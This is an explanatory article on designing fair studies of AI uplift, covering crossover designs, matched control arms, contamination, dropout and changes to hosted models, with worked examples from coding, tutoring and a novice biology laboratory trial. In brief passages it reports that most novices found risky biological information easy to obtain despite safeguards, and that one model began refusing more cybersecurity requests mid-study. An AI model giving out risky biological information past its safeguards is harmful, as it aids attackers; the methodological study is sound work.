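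The study also included a comparison that needs no washout. In the AI session, students gave a first diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. By the public labels, they changed 184 wrong diagnoses to right ones and 59 right ones to wrong ones. Over 2,550 decisions, that is a gain of 4.9 percentage points, the same as the gain between sessions. Their first diagnoses were exactly as accurate as their diagnoses in the session without AI, so expecting help doesn't seem to have made them try less hard. This method measures the effect of seeing advice after committing to an answer, which may differ from the effect of using a tool freely.

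Even a long washout can fail if the first condition changes what people do between sessions. Maria might like the assistant so much that she starts using one at home. Ho and Min suggest measuring such changes before the second session and adjusting for them, but this works only for changes researchers think to measure.

### A crossover in practice: repairing security flaws

*Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed plan for a crossover study, including most parts of a harness, to test whether chatbots help programmers repair security flaws. The researchers are particularly concerned about "fake fixes", repairs that pass the visible tests but leave the program open to attack.

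Participants get short Python programs taken from real open-source projects. Each program comes with a description of what it should do, but participants have to find the flaw themselves. They work in a web app that runs their code, records each run of the visible tests and measures the time until their final submission. The app then runs hidden tests that try other attacks. Each program has a 30-minute limit. Participants start with two training programs, then do four that count, and the whole session takes about three hours.

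The team assigns participants to one of two groups:

| Group | Program 3 | Program 4 | Program 5 | Program 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Without AI | With AI | Without AI | With AI |
| B | With AI | Without AI | With AI | Without AI |

Each participant repairs two programs with AI and two without, and some participants repair each program with AI while others repair it without. The team plans to recruit 60 freelance programmers, who can choose among three small models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5). The result will therefore be weak evidence about the much stronger models now available.

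So far the team has run a pilot with eight PhD students, a 20-minute limit and GPT-4o mini as the only model. The students made 16 submissions in each condition. They took 13.82 minutes on average with AI and 15.59 without it. Two submissions without AI were fake fixes and none with AI were, which is the opposite of what the team expects in the full study.

Neither difference is convincing. The gap in time is 1.77 minutes, but its standard error is about 2 minutes if we treat the submissions as independent. If two fake fixes fell at random among the 32 submissions, both would land in the half done without AI 24% of the time.

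In the pilot, people ran out of time on 7 of the 16 submissions with AI and 5 of the 16 without it. If the average times count each timeout as 20 minutes, the remaining submissions averaged about 9 minutes with AI and 14 without. When using AI, people may have tended either to finish quickly or not to finish, although 16 submissions are too few to be sure. For the main study, the team sensibly plans to treat a timeout as "at least 30 minutes" rather than exactly 30. But its statistical model assumes that AI changes the chance of finishing by the same factor throughout the half hour, and the pilot gives some reason to doubt that.

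#### Does the design neutralize carry-over?

Biolo and colleagues' design balances ordinary practice and fatigue across the two groups. But it doesn't neutralize unequal carry-over, which alternating the conditions makes worse, so their claim that the design "neutralizes carry-over and learning effects" is too broad.

In the table, nobody works in the same condition twice in a row. Three of the four cells without AI come straight after work with AI, and all four do if the two training programs also alternate. In a two-session crossover, only half of the work without AI comes after work with AI. Suppose that using AI makes the next unaided repair one minute slower, and nothing else carries over. A two-session crossover would then overstate the time AI saves by 30 seconds, while the plan in the table would overstate it by 45 seconds, or by a minute if the programs alternate.

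The training programs could also create carry-over. They have the same types of flaw as programs 3 and 4 so that participants can practice the relevant repairs, but what participants learn may depend on whether they repaired a training program themselves or let the chatbot do it.

The team could instead randomly assign people to the orders ABBA, BAAB, AABB or BBAA, where A means working with AI and B means working without it. Penn State's *15.3* calls this design "strongly balanced", because each condition follows itself as often as it follows the other. Any carry-over then adds equally to both conditions and, as Penn State's *15.5* explains, no longer mixes with the treatment effect. This holds only if carry-over is the same whichever condition comes next. If using AI makes people give up more easily afterwards, but only when they work without it, some bias will remain.

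#### Do the planned tests use the pairing?

The team plans to compare the share of fake fixes with Fisher's exact test, which treats every submission as independent. But the 240 submissions will come from 60 people, four each. Treating them as independent usually wastes the advantage of a crossover, because differences in skill between people stay in the comparison. It can also make the result look too certain. If AI helps some people much more than others, one person's two submissions with AI will tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than two submissions from different people.

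Biolo and colleagues account for pairing when they analyze repair times and test each person's average overall score, but not when they test for fake fixes, their main concern. That test, Fisher's, may also have too little power. If 12% of submissions with AI were fake fixes, compared with 5% without it, the test would miss the difference roughly half the time with 120 submissions in each condition.

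Frattini and colleagues recommend mixed models for crossovers instead of simple significance tests. A mixed model treats each score as a sum of several parts:

score = person's usual level + effect of session + effect of order + effect of AI + chance

The team could add an effect for each program, since some will be harder than others. For yes-or-no outcomes such as fake fixes, the same sum can predict the log of the odds. The team could also add a term for carry-over, but a model can separate carry-over from the effect of AI only if the order of conditions allows it.

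Frattini and colleagues checked whether 67 crossover experiments modelled four problems: practice or fatigue, order, differences between people, and carry-over. Only 2 modelled carry-over, and none modelled all four. All the papers cited a set of guidelines on these problems, so crossover experiments in general may do worse.

### When is a parallel-group study better?

Ho and Min suggest a design between a crossover and parallel groups: randomizing afresh in every session, so that some people have AI twice and others never have it. Researchers can then measure carry-over directly by taking everyone who works alone in the second session and comparing those who had AI in the first with those who didn't. But with two sessions, only about half the participants work in both conditions, so the study loses some of the benefit of pairing.

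Another option is to have everyone work alone first, then give AI to a random half for the second session. Nobody works alone after using AI, so AI use can't affect the unaided results. Adjusting for people's first scores multiplies the variance of a parallel-group comparison by 1 − ρ². In the earlier example, with ρ = 0.6, the study would need about 126 people, compared with 40 for a crossover and 196 for parallel groups without a first session. The first session may still change how people respond to the second. Ho and Min describe an experiment on attitudes to foreign aid in which the estimated effect of giving people information differed substantially when researchers had already asked for their opinion.

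*Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (2023) shows that a crossover can remain more powerful than parallel groups despite some carry-over, without producing extra false positives. Study size also matters, because random error shrinks with more people and bias doesn't. With 40 people and ρ = 0.6, a two-session crossover would estimate the effect with a smaller average squared error than parallel groups unless the two carry-over effects differed by more than 0.57 standard deviations. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, people who had used AI went on to solve fewer problems alone, by 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42 standard deviations. Carry-over of that size would not make parallel groups the better choice for 40 people.

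With 400 people, the limit falls to 0.18 standard deviations, below all three of those results. If AI had no effect on the work itself but the carry-over effects differed by 0.2 standard deviations, a crossover with 40 people would falsely report a significant effect 11% of the time instead of the intended 5%, and one with 400 people would do so 61% of the time.

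## What makes the comparison between working with and without AI fair?

Arm fairness means that the arms differ only in what the study sets out to test. It is unrelated to fairness between demographic groups. If the bookkeepers with the assistant get an extra half hour, the firm will credit the assistant for mistakes they find in that time. Testing 800 people instead of eight wouldn't fix this, just as it wouldn't remove carry-over.

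### What has to match

| What should match | How a mismatch could mislead the firm |
|---|---|
| Tasks | One arm gets spreadsheets with more obvious mistakes |
| Time | One arm gets an extra half hour |
| Pay | Only the treatment arm earns a bonus for each mistake found |
| Training | Only the treatment arm attends a workshop, where the trainer mentions common spreadsheet mistakes |
| Instructions | The organiser reminds only one arm to check the totals |
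| Interface | The assistant comes in a new program that also highlights formulas |
| Other resources | The treatment arm has to give up its manuals |
| Attempts | One arm can see its score and hand in a second answer |

Participants in both arms should work under the same rules, but they don't have to work in the same way. If the assistant lets Maria finish in 90 minutes instead of two hours, the time she saves is part of its effect. According to Playtech's *AI la facultate*, a Romanian news article, 194 physics students at Harvard each took one lesson with an AI tutor and another in class. They spent a median of 49 minutes with the tutor and about 60 in class, and their median test scores afterwards were 4.5 and 3.5, respectively. Extra time can't explain the higher scores with the tutor, because those lessons were shorter. If the scores had been lower with the tutor, the shorter lessons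 would have been an obvious possible cause.

Kelly and colleagues advise researchers to log how long people actively work and to report results both with and without an adjustment for time. But adjusting for time removes a real benefit if the assistant makes the work less tedious, so that people keep looking for mistakes for longer.

Participants' pay should also reflect the situation the study is about. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities, notes that real attackers may be highly motivated and suggests an hourly rate that suits participants' skills, plus bonuses for reaching milestones. But the same bonus can motivate the two arms differently. If the firm pays $100 for finding 35 mistakes, and only people with the assistant can realistically find that many, people without it may stop trying.

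Training people to use AI can also teach them about the task. McCaslin and colleagues warn that if only the treatment arm is trained, some of the measured uplift may come from what the trainer accidentally revealed about the subject. Giving both arms the same training avoids this. Encouragement can have an effect too. Zhang and colleagues encouraged the novices in their treatment condition to use the models, so they measured the combined effect of access and encouragement. The firm should do the same only if it would also encourage its staff to use AI after buying licences.

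Researchers often fail to give both arms the same resources apart from the AI. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), participants had to teach themselves about language models for at least three hours a day over three days. The control arm could use anything except a language model, including textbooks, videos, articles and other people, while the treatment arm could use only the free version of ChatGPT. Any difference between the arms could come from gaining ChatGPT or from losing everything else. This design measures what happens when ChatGPT replaces other resources, but most people who get a chatbot keep their search engine. To measure how much a chatbot adds, researchers should let both arms use the same other resources.

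### Assigning people in blocks

Suppose the firm expands its study to 32 bookkeepers, 16 experienced and 16 new to the job. If it picks 16 of the 32 at random to get the assistant, there is a 29% chance that one group will have at least 10 of the experienced people. If experienced bookkeepers find 8 more mistakes on average than new ones, a 10–6 split shifts the difference between the groups' averages by 2 mistakes.

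The firm can prevent this with stratified assignment. It first sorts people by job experience and AI literacy (skill at asking an AI good questions, judging its answers and combining it with other tools). Say this produces four groups of eight. The assignment program then splits each group into blocks of four and, for each block, randomly picks one of the six possible orders for two people with the assistant (A) and two without it (B): AABB, ABAB, ABBA, BAAB, BABA or BBAA. Both arms end up with eight experienced people and eight new ones, and with the same mix of AI literacy.

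The firm has to measure experience and AI literacy before it assigns anyone to a group, because people who have just spent two hours with the assistant may rate their own AI skills differently from people who haven't.

However, blocks make the next assignment easier to guess. A recruiter who sees that the first two people in a block of four got the assistant knows that the next two won't. If the recruiter wants the assistant to look good, they could sign up two weak candidates next and save a strong one for the following block. Hiding upcoming assignments from recruiters is called allocation concealment. To do this, someone who isn't involved in recruitment can keep the list and vary the size of the blocks, or the firm can finish recruiting and then assign everyone at once. Kelly and colleagues also want researchers to report the software and random seed they used, who ran the assignment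 and when, and how they concealed it.

Balance is harder to achieve when researchers assign whole classes rather than individuals. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, studied 2,379 University of Maryland undergraduates taught by only 30 instructors. Playtech reports that the researchers randomly assigned the instructors. With so few instructors, one arm could easily have ended up with stricter markers. In a comparison of sections of the same course, access to the AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

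The tutor itself is unlikely to have done all this damage. According to Playtech, only about 15% of the students with access ever used it. Across the full sample, the average drop was 2.88 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level. If the tutor affected only the students who used it, they would have lost about 20 points each on average. Chance or differences between instructors probably explain some of the drop, although instructors may also have taught differently once their students had a tutor.

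### What should the control arm have?

Uplift depends on what the control arm has instead of the AI, even when everything else matches. Suppose bookkeepers with the manuals and the assistant find 29 mistakes. The table gives made-up results for four possible control arms, each with the manuals.

| Control arm has the manuals and | Mistakes found | Uplift from the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No other tools | 23 | +6 |
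| Web search | 25 | +4 |
| Older error-checking software | 27 | +2 |
| A senior colleague to ask | 30 | −1 |

All four figures are correct, but they measure different things. If the firm is choosing between the assistant and the older software, it needs the +2 figure. If it would keep the software after buying the assistant, both arms should have the software, and the uplift could be different again.

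The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed described similar variety in real studies. Some control groups had only basic internet search, while others had human experts or other software. One expert pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before the coding assistant Copilot. A study of Copilot therefore has to specify whether people "without AI" still have autocomplete.

A British trial of maths tutoring with 165 students aged 13 to 15 used two kinds of control. In the treatment arm, a language model drafted replies and human tutors checked them before sending. According to Black Enterprise's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer ‘Reliable’ Instruction, Study Finds* (2026), these students later solved new kinds of problems 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for students who had human tutors alone. They also corrected their own misconceptions over 90% of the time, compared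 with 65% for students who got pre-written hints. The first comparison is most relevant to a school that already employs tutors, and the second to one that can offer only pre-written hints.

The comparison with human tutors was uneven, though, because the model had detailed records of what each student had studied over the previous 20 weeks, information that human tutors typically lack. Some of the gain may have come from the records rather than the AI.

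#### Search engines that contain AI

Web search used to be an obvious way to give the control arm the internet without AI, but search engines now often show an AI answer above the links. Zhang and colleagues told their control participants to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out these answers. McCaslin and colleagues note that Anthropic has described its control condition as "2023 level online resources", but this is difficult to recreate because people now use AI to write web pages too, and changing a search setting doesn't remove those pages.

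Researchers also have to decide whether the comparison group should have any AI. Suppose bookkeepers find 25 mistakes with plain web search, 27 with a search engine that gives AI answers, and 29 with the assistant. The assistant's uplift is 4 over plain search, which estimates what AI adds in total, and 2 over AI search, which estimates what the assistant adds to the AI people already have. A government that wants to know how far AI has increased what attackers can do needs the first estimate. A developer deciding whether to release one more model may be more interested in the second.

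The Maryland trial measured an addition of this kind, because students in both arms could use ChatGPT or Gemini. It therefore provides little evidence about how students would do without AI.

If researchers always use current tools as the control, they can miss a large change that happens gradually. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem. If each of five models helps people find 2 more mistakes than the model before it, five studies will each show an uplift of only 2, although the total is 10. Researchers with the resources for a third arm could avoid this by using two controls, one without AI and one with the tools people ordinarily use.

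### The Active Site laboratory trial

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). This raised the question of whether such models could help novices do real laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Active Site, a research organisation. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the study as the largest and longest in-person randomized trial of AI in biology.

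The researchers recruited 153 adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half were studying a biological science. Between June and August 2025, they worked alone, using harmless materials, on five tasks that together represent much of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

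#### How the researchers matched the arms

| What had to match | What both arms had |
|---|---|
| Tasks and instructions | The same five goals, with no instructions on how to reach them |
| Time | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with no related study outside them |
| Pay | An hourly rate and a bonus for completing the study |
| Training | Laboratory safety, plus four hours on how to use AI |
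| Equipment | The same kinds of laboratory equipment, study laptops and phones |
| Other resources | Search engines, videos, textbooks and databases, plus forums they could read but not post in |
| Attempts | As many as they wanted |

The treatment arm could also use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, including those released during the study. For the control arm, firewalls on the laptops and the network blocked chatbots and the AI answers in search results. The researchers blocked email and messaging for everyone so nobody could get help from an outside expert.

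All participants took the four-hour AI training before anyone knew who would have access to the models. It covered skills such as writing prompts, uploading images and spotting false answers, without using examples from the study's tasks. If the researchers had trained only the treatment arm, they could not have separated the effect of the models from the effect of anything else people learned in the training.

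The developers had switched off the safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, so the treatment was stronger than what the public gets. This difference may matter less than it seems, because Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of their participants reported little difficulty getting risky biological information despite safeguards.

An independent statistician assigned all 153 people in one batch, so no recruiter could steer the next person into a particular arm. The random seed came from a public service run by the US standards agency that publishes random numbers at set times. The researchers registered in advance which times they would use, so nobody could try several seeds and keep the split they liked best. The assessors didn't know which arm the work came from.

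The two arms worked in separate spaces. This made it harder for people to share the models' answers, but it also added a difference between the arms. If one space had been better organised, any effect of that on performance would have looked like an effect of the models.

#### Would stratifying by skill have helped?

The researchers stratified participants only by morning or afternoon attendance, to make sure everyone had a workstation, and left the balance of skill to chance. Average scores for previous biology experience were 5.0 out of 30 in the treatment arm and 4.4 in the control arm. Fifteen people in the treatment arm had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with seven in the control arm. Some gaps this large are normal when researchers compare many characteristics.

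Stratifying by biology experience or AI experience might not have helped much. Neither predicted who would succeed at cell culture, the only task with enough successes for this kind of analysis. Scores on a reasoning test did predict success, and each additional standard deviation multiplied the odds by about 1.9. Participants took this test at the end of the study, but a future trial could give it at the start and use the scores when assigning participants to groups. Biology experience might matter more in a trial that recruited experts as well as novices.

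#### What the trial found

Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, respectively. With only nine successes in total, the main result was compatible with anything from a large drop in the success rate to more than a doubling.

The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without them (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI. Testing for a difference in either direction would roughly double the p-value. People with models also succeeded at this task about six days earlier on average over the course of the study.

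After seeing how few people had completed the core tasks, the researchers combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that under the model's assumptions there is a 95% probability that the true figure is in that range. They put the probability of any benefit at about 85%. People with AI also got further through the tasks, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

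The later tasks are harder to interpret separately because participants could attempt virus production only after they had succeeded at keeping cells alive. If models help more people get through cell culture, more people in the arm with model access will attempt the next task. Comparing everyone in the two arms still fairly measures the overall effect of access, but it doesn't isolate how much the models help with virus production.

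Four of the 76 people in the control arm admitted to using AI during the study, and another seven didn't answer. Excluding those four didn't change any of the conclusions.

### Does a placebo interface isolate the AI or remove part of the product?

Active Site's control group had no chatbot. Kelly and colleagues prefer a placebo interface, the same screen with the AI features switched off, so that any benefit from extras such as highlighted formulas isn't attributed to the AI. They also advise researchers to make the two versions equally complicated to use and to test both before the study.

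But the firm is buying the whole program, including the highlighting. The interface can also be part of how the AI helps. McCaslin and colleagues note that people are more likely to use an AI tool that is easy and enjoyable, and that extra features, such as sending the model live video from a laboratory bench, can make its answers more useful. That video feature would probably be useless with the AI switched off.

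A placebo interface can also make the control arm do worse than it would in real life. If the firm moves the bookkeepers from their usual spreadsheet program to an unfamiliar one with a chat window that doesn't work, they may find fewer mistakes than usual, which would make the assistant look better than it is.

The firm could settle this with three arms. Suppose people find 23 mistakes with their usual program, 25 with the new program when its AI is off, and 29 when it is on. The new program helps them find 2 more mistakes without AI, and switching the AI on helps them find another 4, so the whole product helps them find 6 more. If the firm can run only two arms and wants to decide whether to buy the product, it should compare the whole product with the usual program. Researchers who want to make a claim about the AI itself need the placebo, which is the new program with its AI off.

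Neither design hides who has the AI. Patients in a drug trial often can't tell whether they were given the drug or a placebo, but Maria knows whether she has the assistant. She may work harder because she expects it to help, and a colleague without it may see little point in trying. During the Active Site study, people without models became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that it had.

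The British tutoring trial is unusual because students didn't know whether they were chatting with a human or an AI. This was possible only because the human tutors also taught by text message. Paskov and colleagues write that when participants do know, researchers have to decide whether expectations distort the results or are part of how people really use AI. For the firm, they are part of real use, because its staff will have the same expectations after it buys the assistant. They are a bigger problem for someone comparing two models, because a famous name could make people try harder with one of them.

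### Should participants be novices or trained users?

A participant can be a novice at the task, at using AI, or at both. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected little uplift among people who had never used generative AI, because they wouldn't know how to use it. The same people might succeed after six months of practice.

Testing untrained users is fair if the firm wants to know what will happen when it gives its current staff the assistant and nothing else. If it gave participants a week of training that the rest of its staff would never get, it would probably overestimate the benefit. In a safety study, however, testing untrained users may make a model look less dangerous than it is, because a determined attacker has time to practise. Most of the experts McCaslin and colleagues interviewed thought that participants in tests of a model's maximum capability should have training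 or previous experience with AI.

Another of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees thought that people often confuse how well users apply AI to a task today with how well they would after a few more years of practice. A trial with ordinary users measures the first. Training participants can bring a study closer to measuring the second, but nobody knows how many hours of training equal years of everyday use.

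It is also unclear how much training would improve results. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often beat the novices who used them, so better users could probably have got more out of the models. Hong and colleagues saw signs of the same problem. Some people in their treatment arm barely used the models, and 40% never uploaded an image to one. Hong and colleagues suggest that the trial may underestimate what more proficient users could achieve. However, people who used the models more didn't do significantly better at cell culture. This is weak evidence against training, because struggling participants may have asked for more help.

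The models were also part of the problem, because they frequently gave incorrect advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found this in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, where they examined the trial's transcripts with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND. More practice at writing prompts might not have helped with questions the models couldn't answer correctly, although someone who knew more biology might have noticed the errors. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so a new trial could find a larger uplift even with equally inexperienced users.

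Researchers could recruit both untrained and trained users and compare the uplift in each group, but this takes far more people. If half the participants are trained, the uplift estimate for each half has twice the variance of the estimate for all participants, so the difference between the two halves has four times the variance.

A parallel-group study that needs 196 people to detect an uplift of 0.4 standard deviations would therefore need 784 to detect a 0.4 difference in uplift between trained and untrained users, and 3,136 to detect a 0.2 difference. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, so most researchers will have to choose the group that matters most for the decision they want to inform.

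## How can the comparison become unfair once the study is running?

Random assignment makes the arms comparable on the first day. After that, people in the control arm may open a chatbot at home, colleagues talk over lunch, some participants leave, and the company that runs the model may change it. Suppose the firm's larger study, with 16 bookkeepers in each arm, runs for several weeks. If nothing went wrong, it would find the same averages as before, 29 mistakes with the assistant and 23 without it.

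### Contamination

Contamination happens when people in the control arm use AI they are not supposed to use. If 4 of the 16 secretly use a chatbot and find 29 mistakes instead of 23, the control average rises to 24.5 and the measured uplift falls from 6 to 4.5. Contamination usually moves the result towards zero, whether AI helps or harms, because it makes the arms more alike. The exception is when people in the control arm use a better tool. In a long study with a pinned version, newer models come out while the firm's assistant stays the same, so a bookkeeper who breaks the rule may have more help than Maria.

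One of the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected much more cheating than in a drug trial, where control patients probably can't get hold of the drug. Bonuses for good results make this worse by giving the control arm a reason to cheat.

Dropping the people who broke the rules can bias the comparison, because they probably differ from those who kept them. For example, a control arm might have 100 people, 95 of whom would score 60 points without AI and five of whom would score 40. The five are struggling, so they use a chatbot and score 48. Without the chatbot, the control arm would have averaged 59. It averages 59.4 if the researchers keep the five and 60 if they drop them, so dropping them causes the larger error in this case.

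### Intention-to-treat and the complier effect

An intention-to-treat analysis avoids this by analyzing everyone in the arm they were assigned to. Kelly and colleagues recommend it as the main analysis, with an estimate of the effect among compliers as a check.

Suppose that 80% of the AI arm and 5% of the control arm use AI, and that the AI arm scores 6 points higher on average. If the arms are otherwise alike, participants fall into three types:

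- 5% use AI whichever arm they are in.
- 20% don't use AI in either arm.
- 75% use AI only if the researchers give them access.

People who always or never use AI do the same thing in both arms, so their assignment shouldn't change their scores. The whole 6-point gap then comes from the 75%, whom statisticians call compliers:

complier effect = 6 / (0.80 − 0.05) = 6 / 0.75 = 8 points

The calculation needs these assumptions:

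- Assignment is random, and the researchers have a score for everyone.
- One person's assignment doesn't affect another person's score.
- Assignment affects scores only by changing whether people use AI.
- Nobody uses AI only when told not to.
- Assignment changes whether at least some people use AI.

The assumption that assignment affects scores only through AI use is often doubtful. If people in the control arm each score one point lower because they feel left out, AI accounts for only 5 of the 6 points between the arms, and the complier effect is 6.7 rather than 8. The assumption also fails if people who cheat use a different model from the one in the study.

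The estimate also depends on how the study defines "use". In an example from Kelly and colleagues, people count as compliant if they use the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks. Someone who uses it for half the tasks then counts as a non-user, and the formula attributes any benefit they got to the compliers, which makes the effect look too large. Counting any use as compliance avoids this, but the result then averages over heavy and light users.

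Researchers also have to know how many people cheated. At Active Site, about 5% of the control arm admitted to using AI, but the rate would have been 14% if everyone who didn't answer had used it too. In the example, replacing 5% with 14% raises the complier effect from 8 to 9.1 points.

Dividing by 0.75 doesn't strengthen the evidence, because it increases the margin of error by the same factor as the estimate. With these rates of use, the difference between the arms would be 25% smaller, so a parallel-group study that needs 196 people when everyone follows their assignment would need about 350.

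The firm needs the 6-point figure to decide about licences. Researchers studying a determined attacker may care more about the 8-point figure. But that figure, the complier effect, is an average for people who use AI because a study gave them access, and attackers may be quite different.

### Spillover between participants

Spillover happens when one person's access to AI affects someone else's results, and it can happen even if everyone follows the rules. If the assistant gives a participant a good checklist for finding mistakes and she shares it with the office, the control arm improves and the measured uplift shrinks. Spillover can also exaggerate uplift. In a software team, developers with AI might write more code for colleagues without AI to review, leaving those colleagues less time for their own work.

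Neither an intention-to-treat analysis nor the complier formula fixes this, because spillover has already changed the control arm's scores. Researchers can instead randomly assign whole offices, so that people who work together are in the same arm. This takes more participants, because people in one office tend to resemble each other. The number needed grows by a factor of

1 + (people per office − 1) × share of the variation in scores that lies between offices

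With eight people per office and a share of 10%, the factor is 1.7, so a study that needed 196 people needs about 333. The analysis must also account for the offices, or the result will look more precise than it is.

### What practitioners do, and what it costs in realism

The experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested several ways to limit contamination and spillover. Each has a likely cost in realism:

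| Remedy | How it helps | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted laptops or network blocks | Participants can't open chatbots on the study's devices | People lose their usual computer and some of their usual websites |
| Monitoring | Researchers can see who used AI | People may work differently when someone is watching |
| Amnesty after the study | People can admit to cheating without a penalty | Little, unless participants hear about it in advance and cheat more |
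| Staggered sessions | The two arms don't meet | People can't swap tips as they would at work |

Paskov and colleagues give no figures for how much cheating these remedies prevent. Blocks work only on devices and networks the researchers control, so a bookkeeper can get around them with a phone on mobile data. An amnesty relies on participants' honesty, but it can at least improve the estimate of how many people cheated.

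If staggering puts one arm in the morning and the other in the afternoon, tiredness can bias the comparison, so the firm should swap the times every week.

The firm could also hold a single two-hour session in a supervised room. This would prevent most cheating, but it wouldn't show how bookkeepers use the assistant after three months at their own desks. The longer and more natural a study is, the more chances people have to use AI or share what they learned from it.

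### Unequal dropout

Dropout biases the result when different kinds of people leave each arm. Suppose the four weakest bookkeepers in the control arm, who would have found 17 mistakes on average, quit because the work is too hard without help. The remaining 12 average 25, so the measured uplift falls from 6 to 4. Kelly and colleagues use a similar example but wrongly say that losing struggling people from the control arm inflates the apparent effect of AI. It shrinks the apparent effect, because the people who remain are stronger.

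Uplift would look too large if the weakest people left the AI arm instead. If four people averaging 23 gave up on the assistant and quit, the other 12 would average 31, and the measured uplift would rise to 8.

Equal dropout rates don't rule out bias. Four weak bookkeepers might leave the control arm because the work is too hard, while four strong ones leave the AI arm because the assistant annoys them. Both losses would make the assistant look less useful.

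Kelly and colleagues recommend tracking dropout in each arm during the study, setting limits in advance that trigger a review or a pause, and interviewing people who leave. The firm should also ask anyone who stops using the assistant to keep handing in work, because an intention-to-treat analysis needs their scores.

If scores are still missing, researchers can calculate the lowest and highest possible uplift. The four people who left the control arm could have found anywhere from 0 to 40 mistakes each, so the full arm's average lies between 18.75 and 28.75, and the uplift lies between 0.25 and 10.25. Researchers can narrow this range by giving more weight to remaining participants who resemble those who left, but this works only if they measured the characteristics that made people leave.

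### Expectations that researchers can't blind

People know whether they have the assistant, so those with it may try harder and those without it may give up. Both reactions exaggerate uplift. Kelly and colleagues describe two other effects. People without AI may work harder to prove they can keep up, which shrinks uplift. People with AI may be excited about a new tool, which exaggerates uplift until the novelty wears off.

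These effects can occur together, so researchers usually can't tell which way the overall bias goes. Researchers can reduce it by not telling participants the result they expect. Kelly and colleagues suggest, for ethical reasons, giving the control arm access to the AI after the study. This might also make participants less resentful. In a crossover, everyone gets a turn with the assistant, although people may save their effort for that session.

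To see how much expectations matter, researchers can ask all participants how much they think AI will help before revealing who gets it, then check whether those who expected more help gain more. A longer study can show whether the gain fades. But people also get better at using an assistant over time, so the gain could hold steady even as a novelty effect wears off.

### When the model changes during the study

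The company that hosts an AI model can change it at any time, whereas the batches of a drug in a trial are meant to be identical. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that, while a team was preparing a cybersecurity study, a model began to refuse more requests even though its name stayed the same. The team could no longer get the earlier version.

If an update to the assistant reaches everyone at once, the comparison between the arms can stay fair. Suppose the assistant helps people find 4 more mistakes before the update and 8 more after it. If half the sessions come before the update, the measured uplift is 6. That average is correct for the period but doesn't describe either version, and the firm can buy only the newer one. If both arms had sessions throughout the study, the firm can also calculate the uplift for each version, though each estimate will be less precise. In a crossover,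 an update between sessions would change the assistant's effect, and researchers could mistake that change for carry-over.

If an update reaches only some participants, people in the same arm have different tools. The study can still measure the average effect of access to whatever the company served, but not the effect of one model. Comparisons between groups can also mislead. If the new bookkeepers happen to get a worse version, the firm may wrongly conclude that the assistant helps experienced staff more.

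Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a change of this kind. In August 2025, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server, which made the replies worse. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some users had much more trouble than others. On Amazon's cloud service, the error affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, so the risk also depended on how people reached the model.

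#### What a pinned version fixes

Researchers can reduce these risks by using a pinned version of the model. Many companies offer endpoints (addresses to which software sends requests) that are supposed to keep serving the same version. The version's name often includes a date, as in gpt-4o-2024-08-06.

But people also use the software around the model, which can change separately. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in March and April 2026 to three changes in its coding tool and related products, while the service that developers use to reach the models directly was unaffected:

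- Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning.
- A bug made the tool keep discarding its earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for more than an hour.
- A new instruction to keep replies short contributed to worse code.

In an uplift study, the idle-session bug would have made the assistant more forgetful for participants who took a long break. Researchers therefore need to record and keep constant the reasoning setting, hidden instructions and app version, as well as the model.

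Researchers should also use the same provider for every participant. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared pairs of providers that offered the same named model and detected differences in 14 of 15 pairs. Researchers who need full control can run an open model on their own computers, but then they can't study closed models such as Claude.

#### Can researchers detect a change?

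Users can't see which model a hosted service runs, but they can send it the same request repeatedly and test whether the replies change. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculate a probability for each possible next token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. These vary slightly even when the model stays the same, so the researchers looked for unusually large shifts in the averages. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes, none of them on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They had no independent record to check these results against. The method also works only on services that reveal probabilities. On OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, only 23% of the endpoints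 they could reach did so.

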